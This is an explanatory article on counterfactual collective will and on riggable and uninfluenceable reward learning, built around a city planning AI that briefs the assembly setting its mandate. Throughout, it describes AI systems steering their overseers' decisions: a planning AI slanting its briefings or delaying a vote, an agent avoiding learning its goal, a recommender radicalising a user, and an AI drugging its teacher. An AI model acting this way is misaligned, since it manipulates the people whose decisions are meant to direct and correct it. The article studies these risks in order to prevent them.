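# What the people would have decided: counterfactual collective will as a goal for AI

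## An AI that serves a collective decision it can influence

Counterfactual collective will is what a group of people would have decided had some stated condition been different. In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, it is one candidate for the goal of an AI that serves a group. A simpler goal is to carry out whatever the electorate, assembly or panel actually decides, but an AI that can influence the decision can then help choose its own goal. The proposed remedy is for the AI to pursue what the group would have decided without the AI's influence, or with better information. The AI cannot change what would have happened in a situation that never came about, so it gains nothing by steering the group towards one decision or another.

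Most of the formal work behind this proposal concerns one person instructing one AI, but much recent research proposes that AI take its direction from groups. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, argue that the most powerful AI systems should follow the "will of humanity", and that a system which affects only some people, such as a local government's, should probably answer to those people. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes a line of work that treats alignment as a collective decision problem and uses tools from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one choice. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, have already adjusted a language model's values to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly.

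### The road mandate and the rail mandate

Suppose a city's assembly must tell its planning AI what to aim for. The AI would plan for short driving times under a road mandate and for as many journeys as possible by train under a rail mandate. The members choose the mandate by majority vote, the AI draws up a transport plan, and the city scores the plan from 0 to 100 against the winning mandate. The same AI briefs the members before the vote, summarising studies, forecasting costs and answering questions.

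The road mandate is easier to score well on. Suppose the AI can score at most 90 under the road mandate and 60 under the rail mandate. These scores don't show which mandate is better for the city. One measures driving times and the other measures train journeys, so a city could reasonably prefer a 60 on rail to a 90 on roads.

Each of the two mandates gives the AI a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes and so defines what the AI should pursue. The AI does not know at the start which reward function is correct, so it needs a learning process, a rule for judging this from what it observes. Here, the rule is to treat the winning mandate's reward function as correct.

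Now suppose the AI chooses its behaviour, including its briefings, to maximise its expected score. If p is the probability that the assembly votes for roads, the expected score is 90p + 60(1 − p) = 60 + 30p. If a neutral briefing leaves the assembly evenly split, p is 0.5 and the AI can expect 75. If a different briefing raises p to 0.6, it can expect 78. The three extra points come entirely from the change in the vote, not from any improvement in the AI's transport planning.

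Persuasion may raise the AI's expected score even if it makes the AI's plans worse. Suppose the effort spent on persuasion lowers every plan's score by two points, whichever mandate wins. The persuasive AI can then expect 76, which is still more than 75, but the city gets a worse road or rail plan than it could have had.

The AI in the example can learn to influence the vote without malice or anything like a plot. It has no attachment to roads, and would push for rail if the two scores were swapped. If the city trains it by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score, then training strengthens briefings that happened to precede a road vote along with good planning. This requires only that the training cover both the briefing and the plan that follows it.

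The AI doesn't have to say anything false to influence the decision, either. A briefing on a large subject has to leave most things out, so whoever or whatever writes it must choose what to include. The AI can open with last winter's rail delays, give the road figures per journey and the rail figures as a total, and suggest that the members hear first from the district with the worst traffic.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same problem with a small model. A child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and will follow the answer. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The reward is 10 for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor, so a child that maximizes reward asks the mother. Both parents answer honestly and the child deceives nobody, but the child has chosen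 its career by choosing whom to ask. When the model adds a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, the child still asks her, because the remaining reward of 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father.

They also ran a version in which both parents would say "doctor". A simulated agent moves around a grid, asks a parent by walking up to them, and gives the two careers equal weight until it does. The agent learned to go straight for the banker's money without asking. It scored 4.9 by its own measure, but −0.1 by the goal that either parent would have given it. In the city, the equivalent would be an AI that found reasons to delay a vote it expected rail to win.

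*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a general test for when such incentives can arise. An AI has an instrumental goal to bring about an event, meaning a goal it pursues as a means to reward, if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. The road vote meets both conditions, since the briefing can cause it and it raises the score.

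One way to cut the first link is to have somebody else write the briefings. This would help, but the members will still want to know what each option would cost and how soon it would open, and the planning AI has the forecasts. Another idea is to train the AI to look only a short way ahead, so that it ignores the later reward for changing someone's mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this idea for individual users and finds that it removes some incentives to influence people but leaves others, such as the incentive to use clickbait, which is rewarded immediately. The paper also shows why looking further ahead is dangerous. In its example, a recommender system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates the first push at −100, but once converted he rates each further push at +100,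 so over three or more steps the system scores best by converting him.

A high score cannot show whether any of this has happened. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) makes the general point that a standard based only on whether expressed preferences are satisfied cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. After a road vote, for example, a city could see a score of 90 in either case.

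### The goal in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues explain the counterfactual remedy with an envelope that contains a written goal. Consider three instructions that somebody might give to a newly built AI:

1. Pursue the goal that lay in the envelope an hour ago.
2. Pursue the goal that will lie in the envelope an hour from now.
3. Pursue the goal that would have lain in the envelope an hour from now, if nobody had switched the AI on.

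The message from an hour ago is already fixed. The AI may have to investigate to find out what it was, but nothing the AI does can change it. The forum post *uninfluenceable agents* describes a learning process of this kind, which an agent cannot influence because its outcome depends only on some outside fact that the agent does not control.

The message an hour from now is different, because the AI can write it. An AI told to achieve the goal in that message scores best by putting an easy goal in the envelope and then achieving it. The planning AI is in the same position when it is told to follow next month's vote, except that it has to influence the members' opinions and can't write the result itself.

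The last instruction depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been otherwise. The AI's goal is set by the message that would have been in the envelope an hour from now if the AI had been switched off. The AI can still open the envelope and write a message itself, but it gains nothing by doing so, because that message is no evidence of what would have been there with the AI switched off. The real envelope is useful to the AI only as evidence. If the AI leaves it alone and a person puts in the note they would have put in anyway, the AI can read the note and learn its goal.

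The city could instruct the AI to follow the mandate that the assembly adopted before the AI arrived. That looks safe, but the assembly may never have voted on the matter, or may have voted before a new hospital and ten thousand new homes changed the question. The counterfactual instruction is attractive because it takes the goal from a later decision, made with later knowledge, that the AI still cannot influence.

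A counterfactual goal removes an AI's reason to influence the decision only under certain conditions. The AI must actually have that goal, and writing it down doesn't guarantee that it will. Somebody must also define "switched off" and "decided" in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that even their toy case needs definitions of "asking" and "parent", which they do not supply. An AI with no reason to change the answer can still have a strong reason to find out what it is. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about the user's preferences. A planning AI might likewise do better by reading the members' private letters.

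### Without the AI, or with better information

The envelope does not specify which condition to change. Two answers are both called what the people "would have decided", and they can imply opposite mandates.

The absence counterfactual removes the AI's influence on the group. In the city, this means working out how the assembly would have voted if the planning AI had briefed nobody and the members had read papers from the city's own staff, as they did in earlier years. Everitt and colleagues describe a single-user version, in which the AI pursues the goal it would have received if it had followed a fixed, safe course of action throughout. They cautiously suggest that this goal may be a good indication of what a user wants when nobody has manipulated them.

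The idealized counterfactual is how the assembly would have voted under better conditions, with accurate figures, several weeks of hearings and time to argue. The closest existing practice is the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive balanced information and discuss the question. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call the argument for such polls "fundamentally counterfactual", since the result represents what a more informed and deliberative public would think, which may differ from what the actual public thinks.

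The absence counterfactual and the idealized counterfactual can give different results. Suppose the staff papers contain an old estimate that makes rail look twice as expensive as it is. Without the AI, the members would read the estimate and vote for roads, but with accurate figures and time for hearings they would vote for rail. If the AI's actual briefing corrected the error, the absence counterfactual removes that correction along with any steering, because both are influence, while the idealized counterfactual keeps the correction.

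Carroll and colleagues find faults in both versions for individuals. Judging an AI by the preferences a person would have had without it rules out having the AI help that person form better ones. Judging it by one privileged set of preferences, as in coherent extrapolated volition (Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer), requires a moral judgment about which set is correct. For an assembly, the idealized version also restores the planning AI's incentive to influence the decision if that AI itself supplies the account of what the members would have learned from accurate information. The AI can then steer the decision through that account.

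### Three questions for the proposal

All of this assumes that there is a fact about how the assembly would have voted. That is plausible if forty of fifty members have wanted rail for years, but less so if the vote would have depended on two wavering members and the order of the speeches. The answer may then be indeterminate, which is worse than being unknown. Revel and Pénigaud take the stronger view that the collective will is fundamentally indeterminate and has no form independent of the procedure used to elicit it. If they are right, "what the assembly would have decided" means little until someone specifies the procedure.

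Even where there is a fact about what people would have decided, no one can observe it, because the vote did not happen. Everitt and colleagues think an AI could estimate its counterfactual goal if the causes are stable, learnable and the same in the actual and imagined situations. These conditions are hard for an assembly to meet, especially if its members have come to get most of their information from the AI, because there is then little recent evidence of how they decide without it.

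A final question is why the imagined decision should bind anyone. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent built this way may ignore a real correction to its goal if the correction would not have happened under the imagined conditions. In the city, the members could sincerely vote for rail and the AI could still plan roads because, according to its model, they would have chosen roads without it. They might object that they are the assembly and that the imagined one has no authority. Revel and Pénigaud give this objection some support when they warn against using AI-generated representations of a collective judgement to make binding decisions. A defender of the proposal would answer that the AI may have brought about the result of the real vote.

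## When a goal counts as uninfluenceable

Whether an AI can steer its own goal depends on what it can do, what it believes about the people it answers to, and how it works out its goal from what it observes. Armstrong and colleagues define two levels of protection in these terms. A learning process is unriggable if the AI cannot push its expected result towards any particular goal. It is uninfluenceable if the AI's actions can help it discover its goal but cannot affect what that goal is. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an AI with an unriggable process may still be able to interfere with the assembly's decision.

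### The assembly in symbols

Suppose the planning AI has one choice to make, which is whether the engineers or the residents brief the assembly first. The members hear both and then vote for road or rail. To keep the paper's numbers, a successful plan now scores 10 under the road mandate and 1 under the rail mandate. The model needs six symbols:

- A history, h, is the full record of what the AI did and observed, such as "engineers first, then a vote for road".
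- A policy, π, is the rule by which the AI chooses its actions.
- An environment, μ, is everything outside the AI that determines what it will observe after each thing it might do. Here the environment is the assembly's pattern of response. The label road/rail stands for an assembly that votes for road if the engineers go first and for rail if the residents go first. The other patterns are road/road, rail/road and rail/rail.
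- The prior, ξ, is the probability that the AI gives to each environment before it acts.
- A reward function, R, scores complete histories. R_road and R_rail are the two candidates.
- The learning process, ρ, gives each reward function a probability once the history is complete, written P(R | h, ρ). In the city, it gives probability 1 to the reward function of the winning mandate.

The AI sees the history but never the environment itself. A learning process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule, η, that attaches goals directly to environments and yields the same probabilities as ρ for every R and every h:

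P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

The last term is what the AI infers about its environment μ from the history. The term before it is the goal that η assigns to each environment, and the sum weights these goals by the environments' probabilities. The AI's actions can change how much it learns about μ, but they cannot change μ itself, which was fixed before the AI acted, or the goal that η assigns to it.

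Unriggability is a condition on averages. Let e_ρ(h) be the average of the reward functions that the AI might be left with after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if the following sum is the same for every policy π, starting from any partial history h_m:

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) e_ρ(h)

With only two mandates, this means that the AI's chance of ending up with the road mandate is the same whatever it does.

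The idea comes from a rule about evidence. Someone who is 50% sure that a hidden coin shows heads must expect, on average, to be 50% sure after looking. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a forum post that introduces the 2020 paper, describes a coin left on a rock. A visitor will see it in an hour and must predict how it will lie in two hours. The visitor starts at 50% and then goes by the last observation. This looks like ordinary learning, except that the visitor may also turn the coin over. An older post, *Reward function learning the learning process*, includes the same requirement in its definition of an unriggable learning process, which must be Bayesian (it updates by the rules of probability) and independent of the AI's policy.

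### What the AI believes about the briefing order

The same learning process, "follow the winning mandate", can be riggable, unriggable or uninfluenceable. The difference lies in the AI's prior.

Suppose the AI is certain that the assembly is of the road/rail kind. It will end up with R_road if it puts the engineers first and R_rail if it puts the residents first, so the process is riggable. The AI also learns nothing from the vote, since it knew the result of either order in advance.

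Now suppose the AI considers all four patterns equally likely. If the engineers go first, the assembly votes for road under two of the four patterns, road/road and road/rail. If the residents go first, it votes for road under road/road and rail/road. In both cases, the chance of a road mandate is one half and the AI expects a score of 5.5, so the process is unriggable.

It is still influenceable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove this kind of claim by contradiction. Here, we can assume some rule η attaches a goal to each pattern and ask which goal it attaches to road/rail.

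1. Suppose the AI puts the engineers first and the members vote for road. Only road/road and road/rail remain possible, and they are equally likely. The learning process says that R_road is correct with probability 1. So the average of P(R_road | η, road/road) and P(R_road | η, road/rail) must be 1. Neither probability can exceed 1, so both equal 1.
2. Suppose instead that the AI puts the residents first and the members vote for rail. Only road/rail and rail/rail remain possible. By the same reasoning, P(R_rail | η, road/rail) must be 1, which makes P(R_road | η, road/rail) equal to 0.

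The same probability cannot be both 1 and 0, so no such η exists. The contradiction comes from the patterns where the order of the briefings matters. A road/rail assembly has no mandate for the AI to discover until somebody sets that order. The AI's choice helps produce the mandate, even though the AI cannot tell in advance which one it will produce.

If the AI believes that the briefing order never matters, the learning process is uninfluenceable. Suppose it gives probability one half each to road/road and rail/rail. The rule η can then assign R_road to the first pattern and R_rail to the second, which reproduces the learning process exactly. Under either briefing order, the AI learns which kind of assembly it is dealing with.

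In this small model, the process is unriggable exactly when the AI considers road/rail and rail/road equally likely. It is uninfluenceable, which is a stronger property, only when the AI gives both zero probability. Even a one-in-a-hundred chance that the order of speakers would swing the vote makes the process influenceable, and few real assemblies could rule that out.

Both properties concern the AI's beliefs, which may be wrong. An AI that mistakenly thinks the order never matters satisfies the definition and has no incentive to steer the members, but each briefing it schedules could still decide the vote by accident. A reader commenting on *Learning and manipulating learning* makes the related complaint that if people's choice of goal is clearly open to influence, an AI whose prior rules this out must hold strange assumptions about the world, which could make its behaviour unsafe or wasteful.

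### Accepting a sure loss

An AI with a riggable process may do worse by every mandate it could have been given. Suppose the assembly is certain to be of the road/rail kind, and putting the engineers first delays the plan and lowers its score by one point, whichever mandate wins.

| Briefing order | Score under the road mandate | Score under the rail mandate | Mandate the assembly adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
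| Engineers first | 9 | 0 | Road |
| Residents first | 10 | 1 | Rail |

Putting the residents first scores one point higher under either mandate. Like the child who accepts a penalty to ask the mother, the AI still puts the engineers first, because that leads to the road mandate and a score of 9, while putting the residents first leads to the rail mandate and a score of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an AI which maximises its expected score under an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled, without changing the structure of the process, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A city might find that its riggable AI behaves well, but that would be luck in how the two mandates happen to be scored.

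Riggable processes can also give an AI a reason to stop learning. In an example from *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. Two guards know the answer, but one always lies. The AI's rule is to accept the honest guard's answer as the truth once it is 99% sure which guard is honest. Suppose it is 98% sure, expects the honest guard to say "cake", and would find "death" much easier to deliver. It then scores best by asking no more questions, or by forcing the honest guard to change the answer before it reaches 99%.

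### Why an even chance is not enough

Since an unriggable process rules out the sure loss, it might seem good enough for the city. There are several reasons to doubt it.

Uninfluenceability is easily lost. The definition has to hold from every partial history, including those in which the AI has learned more about the members. If the AI that considers all four patterns equally likely can study the members before it sets the briefing order, it may discover that the assembly is of the road/rail kind, and it can then choose the mandate. The equal probabilities protected the vote only while the AI didn't know which pattern held, and a planning AI that answers the members' questions all day will soon learn that.

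Even where the property holds, the AI can replace the assembly's decision with another process that has the same odds. Suppose the AI must follow whichever mandate the city adopts first, and it can have the mandate drawn by lot in January instead of waiting for the vote in June. If the vote was equally likely to go either way, the lot doesn't change the odds, so the process is unriggable. The AI may well prefer the lot because it gains five months to plan, but then the members' opinions have no effect on which mandate is chosen.

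Armstrong and colleagues give a sharper case from chess. If a coin lands heads, an agent plays white and its reward function gives a reward of 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and its reward function gives a reward of 1 if white does not win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function has probability one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent should always swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning it. In the city, if road and rail were equally likely to win, a clerk who swapped the road and rail votes would likewise leave the odds unchanged but reverse every result.

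### The theorem linking the two properties

The 2020 paper's main theorem is that every process that is unriggable for a given prior has a corresponding uninfluenceable process, with its own prior over a possibly larger set of environments. Both priors give the same probabilities for what the AI will observe after any action. Both processes have the same average reward function after every complete history, so the same behaviour is optimal under both.

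The equivalence holds for averages but not for the individual reward functions, and it requires a rich enough set of environments. The full set of deterministic environments, in which each series of actions leads to exactly one series of observations, is always rich enough.

The assembly with four equally likely patterns already has a rich enough set, and the paper's solution for the equivalent case shows what the theorem delivers. The new rule attaches these goals to the patterns:

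- In road/road, the goal is 3/2 R_road − 1/2 R_rail.
- In road/rail and rail/road, the goal is 1/2 R_road + 1/2 R_rail.
- In rail/rail, the goal is 3/2 R_rail − 1/2 R_road.

If the engineers go first and the members vote for road, the AI averages the goals for road/road and road/rail and gets exactly R_road. A success is worth 14.5 under the first goal and 5.5 under the second, which average to 10. The same calculation also gives the correct goal in the other three histories.

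But nobody in the assembly proposed to pursue one and a half times the road score minus half the rail score. The theorem keeps the AI's behaviour the same and changes the description of its goal until the goal depends only on the environment. So uninfluenceability alone cannot guarantee good behaviour. The chess agent's process is unriggable, so by the theorem there is an uninfluenceable process under which it is still best to swap the rewards and lose on purpose. The city needs an uninfluenceable process whose goals the members would recognise.

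A purely algebraic repair has the same weakness. Armstrong and colleagues show that a riggable process can be made unriggable by adding a correction to the reward function after each action. Suppose the AI can either keep a standing road mandate or call a new vote that is equally likely to go either way, and the repair uses "keep the mandate" as its reference point. After a vote for road, the AI would pursue 3/2 R_road − 1/2 R_rail. After a vote for rail, it would pursue 1/2 R_road + 1/2 R_rail. The average is R_road, as the repair requires, but members who voted for rail would get an AI that gave road equal weight.

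### Building the counterfactual goal

The counterfactual construction produces an uninfluenceable process from any learning process, and it does so without inventing strange mixtures of goals. It needs one extra ingredient, a default policy, which is a fixed course of action that the AI is imagined to have followed. If π now stands for that policy, the new rule is:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

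The left-hand side is the probability that R is the correct reward function in environment μ. The rule η_π depends on the default policy π. The right-hand side is a sum over all complete histories h. For each history, P(h | π, μ) is the probability that it would have occurred in this environment if the AI had followed the default policy, and P(R | h, ρ) is the probability that the original learning process ρ assigns to R after that history.

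In the city example, the AI keeps its old rule, "follow the winning mandate", but applies it to the vote that would have taken place under the default policy. The formula doesn't include the AI's actual actions, which matter only as a source of evidence, as with the envelope.

Suppose the default is to put the engineers first. A road/rail assembly would have voted for road under the default, so the AI's goal is R_road even if the AI actually puts the residents first and the members vote for rail. Now consider again the AI that thinks all four patterns are equally likely. If it puts the residents first and sees a vote for rail, the assembly could be road/rail or rail/rail. The first would have voted for road under the default and the second for rail, so the AI still considers both goals equally likely. It could learn which goal it has by putting the engineers first, which gives it a reason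 to do so, but doing so would not change the goal.

The default policy may also involve chance. If it tosses a coin to decide who speaks first, each mandate in a road/rail assembly has a one-half probability of being correct, and further study cannot change that. An AI that maximises its expected score would plan for roads, since a one-half chance of 10 is worth more than a one-half chance of 1. A fair coin therefore does not make the AI impartial between the mandates.

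The construction predates the 2020 paper. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call it the policy counterfactual and illustrate it with a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it gains a point for each drink it serves to a guest with a wristband and loses a point for each drink it serves to one without. It also loses a point each time it asks for identification. Humans check one guest in a hundred, and the robot loses a point if the check shows that it got the wristband wrong. A guest's appearance matches their true age group only two thirds of the time.

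A robot that gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough can expect about 0.50 points per guest, while one that gives everyone a wristband can expect 0.99. The robot therefore learns to turn guests into customers by giving them all wristbands. The remedy is to reward the robot according to whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. It then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes to be old enough.

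A robot that followed the default policy in this example would do badly, losing a point per guest on average. That does no harm, because the policy only defines the goal and the robot never has to follow it. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the method is of no use where people want the event to give them actual control over the AI. This is a serious drawback for an assembly that expects its real vote to count.

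The wristband case is also easier than the assembly in that it has an obvious default: checking identification. A guest's age is already a fact before the robot does anything, and checking identification reveals it. In a road/rail assembly, neither briefing order reveals a mandate that already existed.

Everitt and colleagues call their single-user version counterfactual reward modelling. Their diagram shows most events twice, once as they actually happen and once as they would have happened under a safe policy. The AI's reward depends on the actual outcomes and the imagined feedback. For the city, this means judging a real transport plan against the mandate of an imagined assembly.

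In the gridworld example, an expert and a fool will each tell the agent what to collect. The safe policy covers only the half of the map where the expert stands. The agent may explore everywhere and listen to both, but it can work out that it would have heard only the expert under the safe policy, so it follows the expert's feedback. The designers keep the fool's advice out of the goal by choosing a safe policy that never reaches the fool.

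Everitt and colleagues compare this with a more direct way of making a learning process uninfluenceable, in which the AI assumes that the user has a true goal and treats everything the user says as evidence about it. The designers must then specify how people's statements relate to their true goals, because the AI never observes a true goal and so can't learn this relation from data. If the designers wrongly give the expert and the fool equal credibility, for example, the agent may consult both and average their answers. A counterfactual goal avoids part of this problem because it refers to a kind of feedback or vote that the AI can observe in other circumstances.

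### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in the small world of the child and the two parents. The agent starts next to the father and two squares from the mother. A pile of money lies one step north and a stethoscope one step south. As before, the money is worth the banker's reward of 10 and the stethoscope the doctor's reward of 1, and each move subtracts 0.1. The researchers trained the agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, and ran the training 1,000 times for each setup.

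The researchers compared a standard agent, which adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, with a counterfactual agent whose default policy was to walk straight to the mother. The counterfactual agent's goal is therefore whatever the mother would say, and they counted that as the correct goal for both agents. In the assembly example, asking the mother corresponds to putting the engineers first.

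| What the parents would answer | Standard agent, by its own measure | Standard agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four patterns equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", both agents end up with the money. The counterfactual agent already knows what the mother would say and takes one step north. The standard agent knows it too, but its rule counts only an answer it has actually received, so it takes five moves to walk to the mother and back. This is the sure loss again, because going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions.

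When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent takes the money without asking. The parents' answer applies to the counterfactual agent even if it doesn't ask, so it goes straight to the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

With all four patterns equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects to score 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", an average of 5.2. But half the time the mother would have disagreed with him, so the agent fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3. Its true average is therefore 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0.

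The result where both parents say "doctor" is the most persuasive, because any default policy that involved asking a parent would have set the same goal. The gap between 5.0 and 2.45 depends on the researchers' choice of default. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been the correct one, and both agents would have asked him and averaged 5.2. The experiments show that the definitions work as intended in a world of twelve squares, with agents that were given accurate beliefs about how the parents might answer. They do not test whether an AI could estimate what a real assembly would have done.

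### What the property leaves open

A goal can be uninfluenceable and still be wrong. Suppose the city tells the AI to plan for roads whatever the assembly decides. The learning process then gives R_road probability 1 after every history, and the rule that attaches R_road to every environment reproduces that process. Neither the AI nor anyone else can influence the goal. By the formal definition, this process is as good as one that tracks the members' considered wishes.

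An uninfluenceable goal can still give an AI an incentive to manipulate people. The comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of an AI whose fixed goal is to make its human teacher smile. The AI cannot change that goal, but it has a strong reason to drug the teacher. A mandate such as "maximise residents' satisfaction with transport" would create a similar danger for the city. Even if the AI had no influence over the assembly's choice of that mandate, it could score well by running a publicity campaign while the trains stayed late. Uninfluenceability only stops the AI from affecting which goal is chosen, so the city has to make sure by other means that the goal does not reward changing people's minds.

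A further difficulty is that the formula takes the default policy as given. In a road/rail assembly, a default policy in which the engineers brief the members first gives the AI the goal R_road, and one in which the residents do so gives it R_rail. Both versions are uninfluenceable, and the definitions give no reason to prefer either. The phrase "without the AI's influence" doesn't settle the choice, because somebody has to brief the members first even if the AI does nothing. Whoever writes the default policy can therefore choose the mandate, even though the AI no longer can.

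## What "without the AI's influence" can mean

A default policy has to specify who briefs the assembly first, when the imagined situation begins, what else the AI does in it, and what the members read in place of the AI's briefing. This complete description is the baseline, and several quite different baselines fit the words "without the AI's influence".

Suppose the city commissioned its planning AI three years ago. Since then, the AI has run the bus timetable, answered members' questions about parking and road repairs, and reported nearly every result in minutes saved per journey. Many members now think about transport in minutes saved. The members vote on the road and rail mandates next month.

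| Baseline | What stays fixed | What changes | Past influence that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever built the AI | Everything up to three years ago | All that followed, perhaps including who won seats | None |
| The AI exists but stays silent on this question | Its other work, past and future | It gives no briefing on the mandates | All of it |
| The city switches the AI off today | Everything up to today | All its work stops | All of it, though some may fade before the vote |
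| Another AI stands in its place | The city has an AI adviser | What the adviser includes and how it presents it | None if the swap happened three years ago, all of it if the swap happens today |
| The AI speaks only as a neutral source would | The members get a briefing from the AI | The content of the briefing | Whatever came before the neutral briefings began |

Only the never-built baseline is sure to remove the habit of counting minutes, but it removes much else too. The buses would still run to the old timetable, and members who had put up with late buses for three more years might vote for rail for that reason alone. Such a world is also very different from the one in the city's recent records, and the difference grows as the city relies more on the AI.

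If the AI stays silent on one question, there has to be a rule for what that silence covers. If a member asks what a new bus depot would cost, for example, the answer bears on the mandates without mentioning them. Members who are used to a briefing would also notice its absence and might guess the reason. Switching the AI off instead could make the buses run late in the weeks before the vote, and the switch-off itself might then turn members against public transport.

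The counterfactual removes the AI's reason to steer the members only if the baseline starts no later than the AI's goal does and replaces everything the AI does from then on. Suppose the switch-off baseline starts "today", meaning whichever day the AI works out what its goal requires. The AI can praise roads on Monday, and by Tuesday it has already persuaded the assembly that is imagined voting without it. A baseline in which the AI is silent only on this question also fails, because the AI can influence the members' views through its answers about parking. The never-built baseline meets both conditions. A switch-off, a replacement AI or a neutral source can too, if it starts early enough and covers all the AI's work.

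Researchers who measure how much social media algorithms amplify some posts over others have already had to choose among such baselines. Carroll and colleagues list the most common one, a feed that shows the newest posts first, along with a different recommender system, random posts and no platform at all. These correspond to different entries in the table. A newest-first feed, for example, is an attempt at a neutral source, although it favours whoever posts most often.

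People ask for neutrality but disagree about what it is. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence its users, and many wanted AI to be "impartial" or "unbiased". Among those who named a particular bias, some objected to a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others to a "woke/liberal" one. In the city, a motorists' club and a rail users' group might each reject the paper that the other considers neutral.

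### Whose influence goes

Taking away the AI leaves everyone else who influences the members, including parties, advertisers and the company that made the AI. Some of the company's influence works through the AI, since the company may have designed the briefing template that puts minutes saved at the top of the page. Kanwal and Tran's model of how AI changes preferences has one variable for the system's own actions and another for the "interaction structure", meaning how the system presents information and frames options, which designers and institutions control. A baseline that replaces the AI's choices but keeps the template therefore keeps part of the company's influence. The never-built baseline removes the template too, but the company's lobbyists may still be active.

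*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) surveys ways someone could bias an AI that follows a society's combined values. They can change who counts as a member of the society, what values the members hold, or how the AI's designers combine those values. The designers themselves can also bias the AI, for instance by asking people loaded questions. An AI could therefore follow a result that people had manipulated, even if the AI had no influence on that result.

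The absence counterfactual removes the AI's corrections along with its steering, so it may even strengthen these other influences. For example, if a parking company runs advertisements that overstate the cost of rail, the baseline includes the advertisements but not the AI's reply to them.

The city could also remove the advertisements from the baseline, but it would then have to decide which other influences to remove. Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include ethics teaching, which changes people's values and is arguably good. He argues that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell good manipulations from bad ones. They cannot derive it from the society's combined values, because the standard helps determine what those values are.

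### Four ways to compute the change

Even after the city has chosen a baseline, a system can interpret "the AI did not brief the assembly" in different ways. In the forum post *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, Armstrong uses the example of a juror to distinguish four ways to compute a counterfactual.

A juror must decide whether RM killed Tybalt. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that RM took part in a street brawl. The judge interrupts, explains that RM's conviction for the brawl is spent, and tells the jury to act as if he had not been in it. If RM was in the brawl, he is almost certainly of bad character, and if he is of bad character, the other evidence makes him almost certainly guilty. The verdict therefore depends heavily on how the juror follows the judge's instruction.

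On the **causal** reading, the juror sets "RM was in the brawl" to false and cuts it off from whatever would have caused it, while everything the juror has observed stays true. The juror must then explain why the journalist mentioned a brawl and why the judge reacted. The best remaining explanation may be a conspiracy to frame RM. Conspirators would not need to frame him if he were guilty, so the juror concludes that he is innocent. The judge clearly did not intend the juror to reason this way.

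The planning AI could make the same mistake. It supposes that it gave no briefing, but it still has the minutes, in which nine members quote its cost forecast to the nearest thousand. It infers that somebody leaked the figures and that there may be an organised road lobby inside the assembly. It then raises its estimate of the road vote, even though there was no leak.

The result of the causal method also depends on which event caused the other. If appointing the AI as the city's adviser led to the briefing, cutting out the briefing leaves the appointment in place. But if the city appointed the AI because of a successful trial briefing, cutting out that briefing removes the appointment too. Armstrong makes this point with gang membership, which might lead to a brawl or, if the brawl is an initiation, result from it.

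The formula for counterfactual goals in the previous section avoids the conspiracy problem. It uses the actual record only to infer what kind of assembly the AI is dealing with, then reruns the whole history under the default policy. Nobody quotes the forecast there, so the AI doesn't have to explain why anyone would. An AI told only to "act as though you had not briefed them" lacks this protection.

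**Evidential.** The juror again sets the brawl to false but cuts no causal links, so the events before it must also be consistent with that change. If RM has a gang tattoo and everyone in the gang joined the brawl, the juror might have to explain the tattoo by imagining a mad tattooist who marks people in their sleep. The planning AI likewise treats the absence of a briefing as evidence. It might notice in the records that it has usually stayed silent at meetings about minor matters. It would then infer that the members considered the mandate minor, and predict a careless vote.

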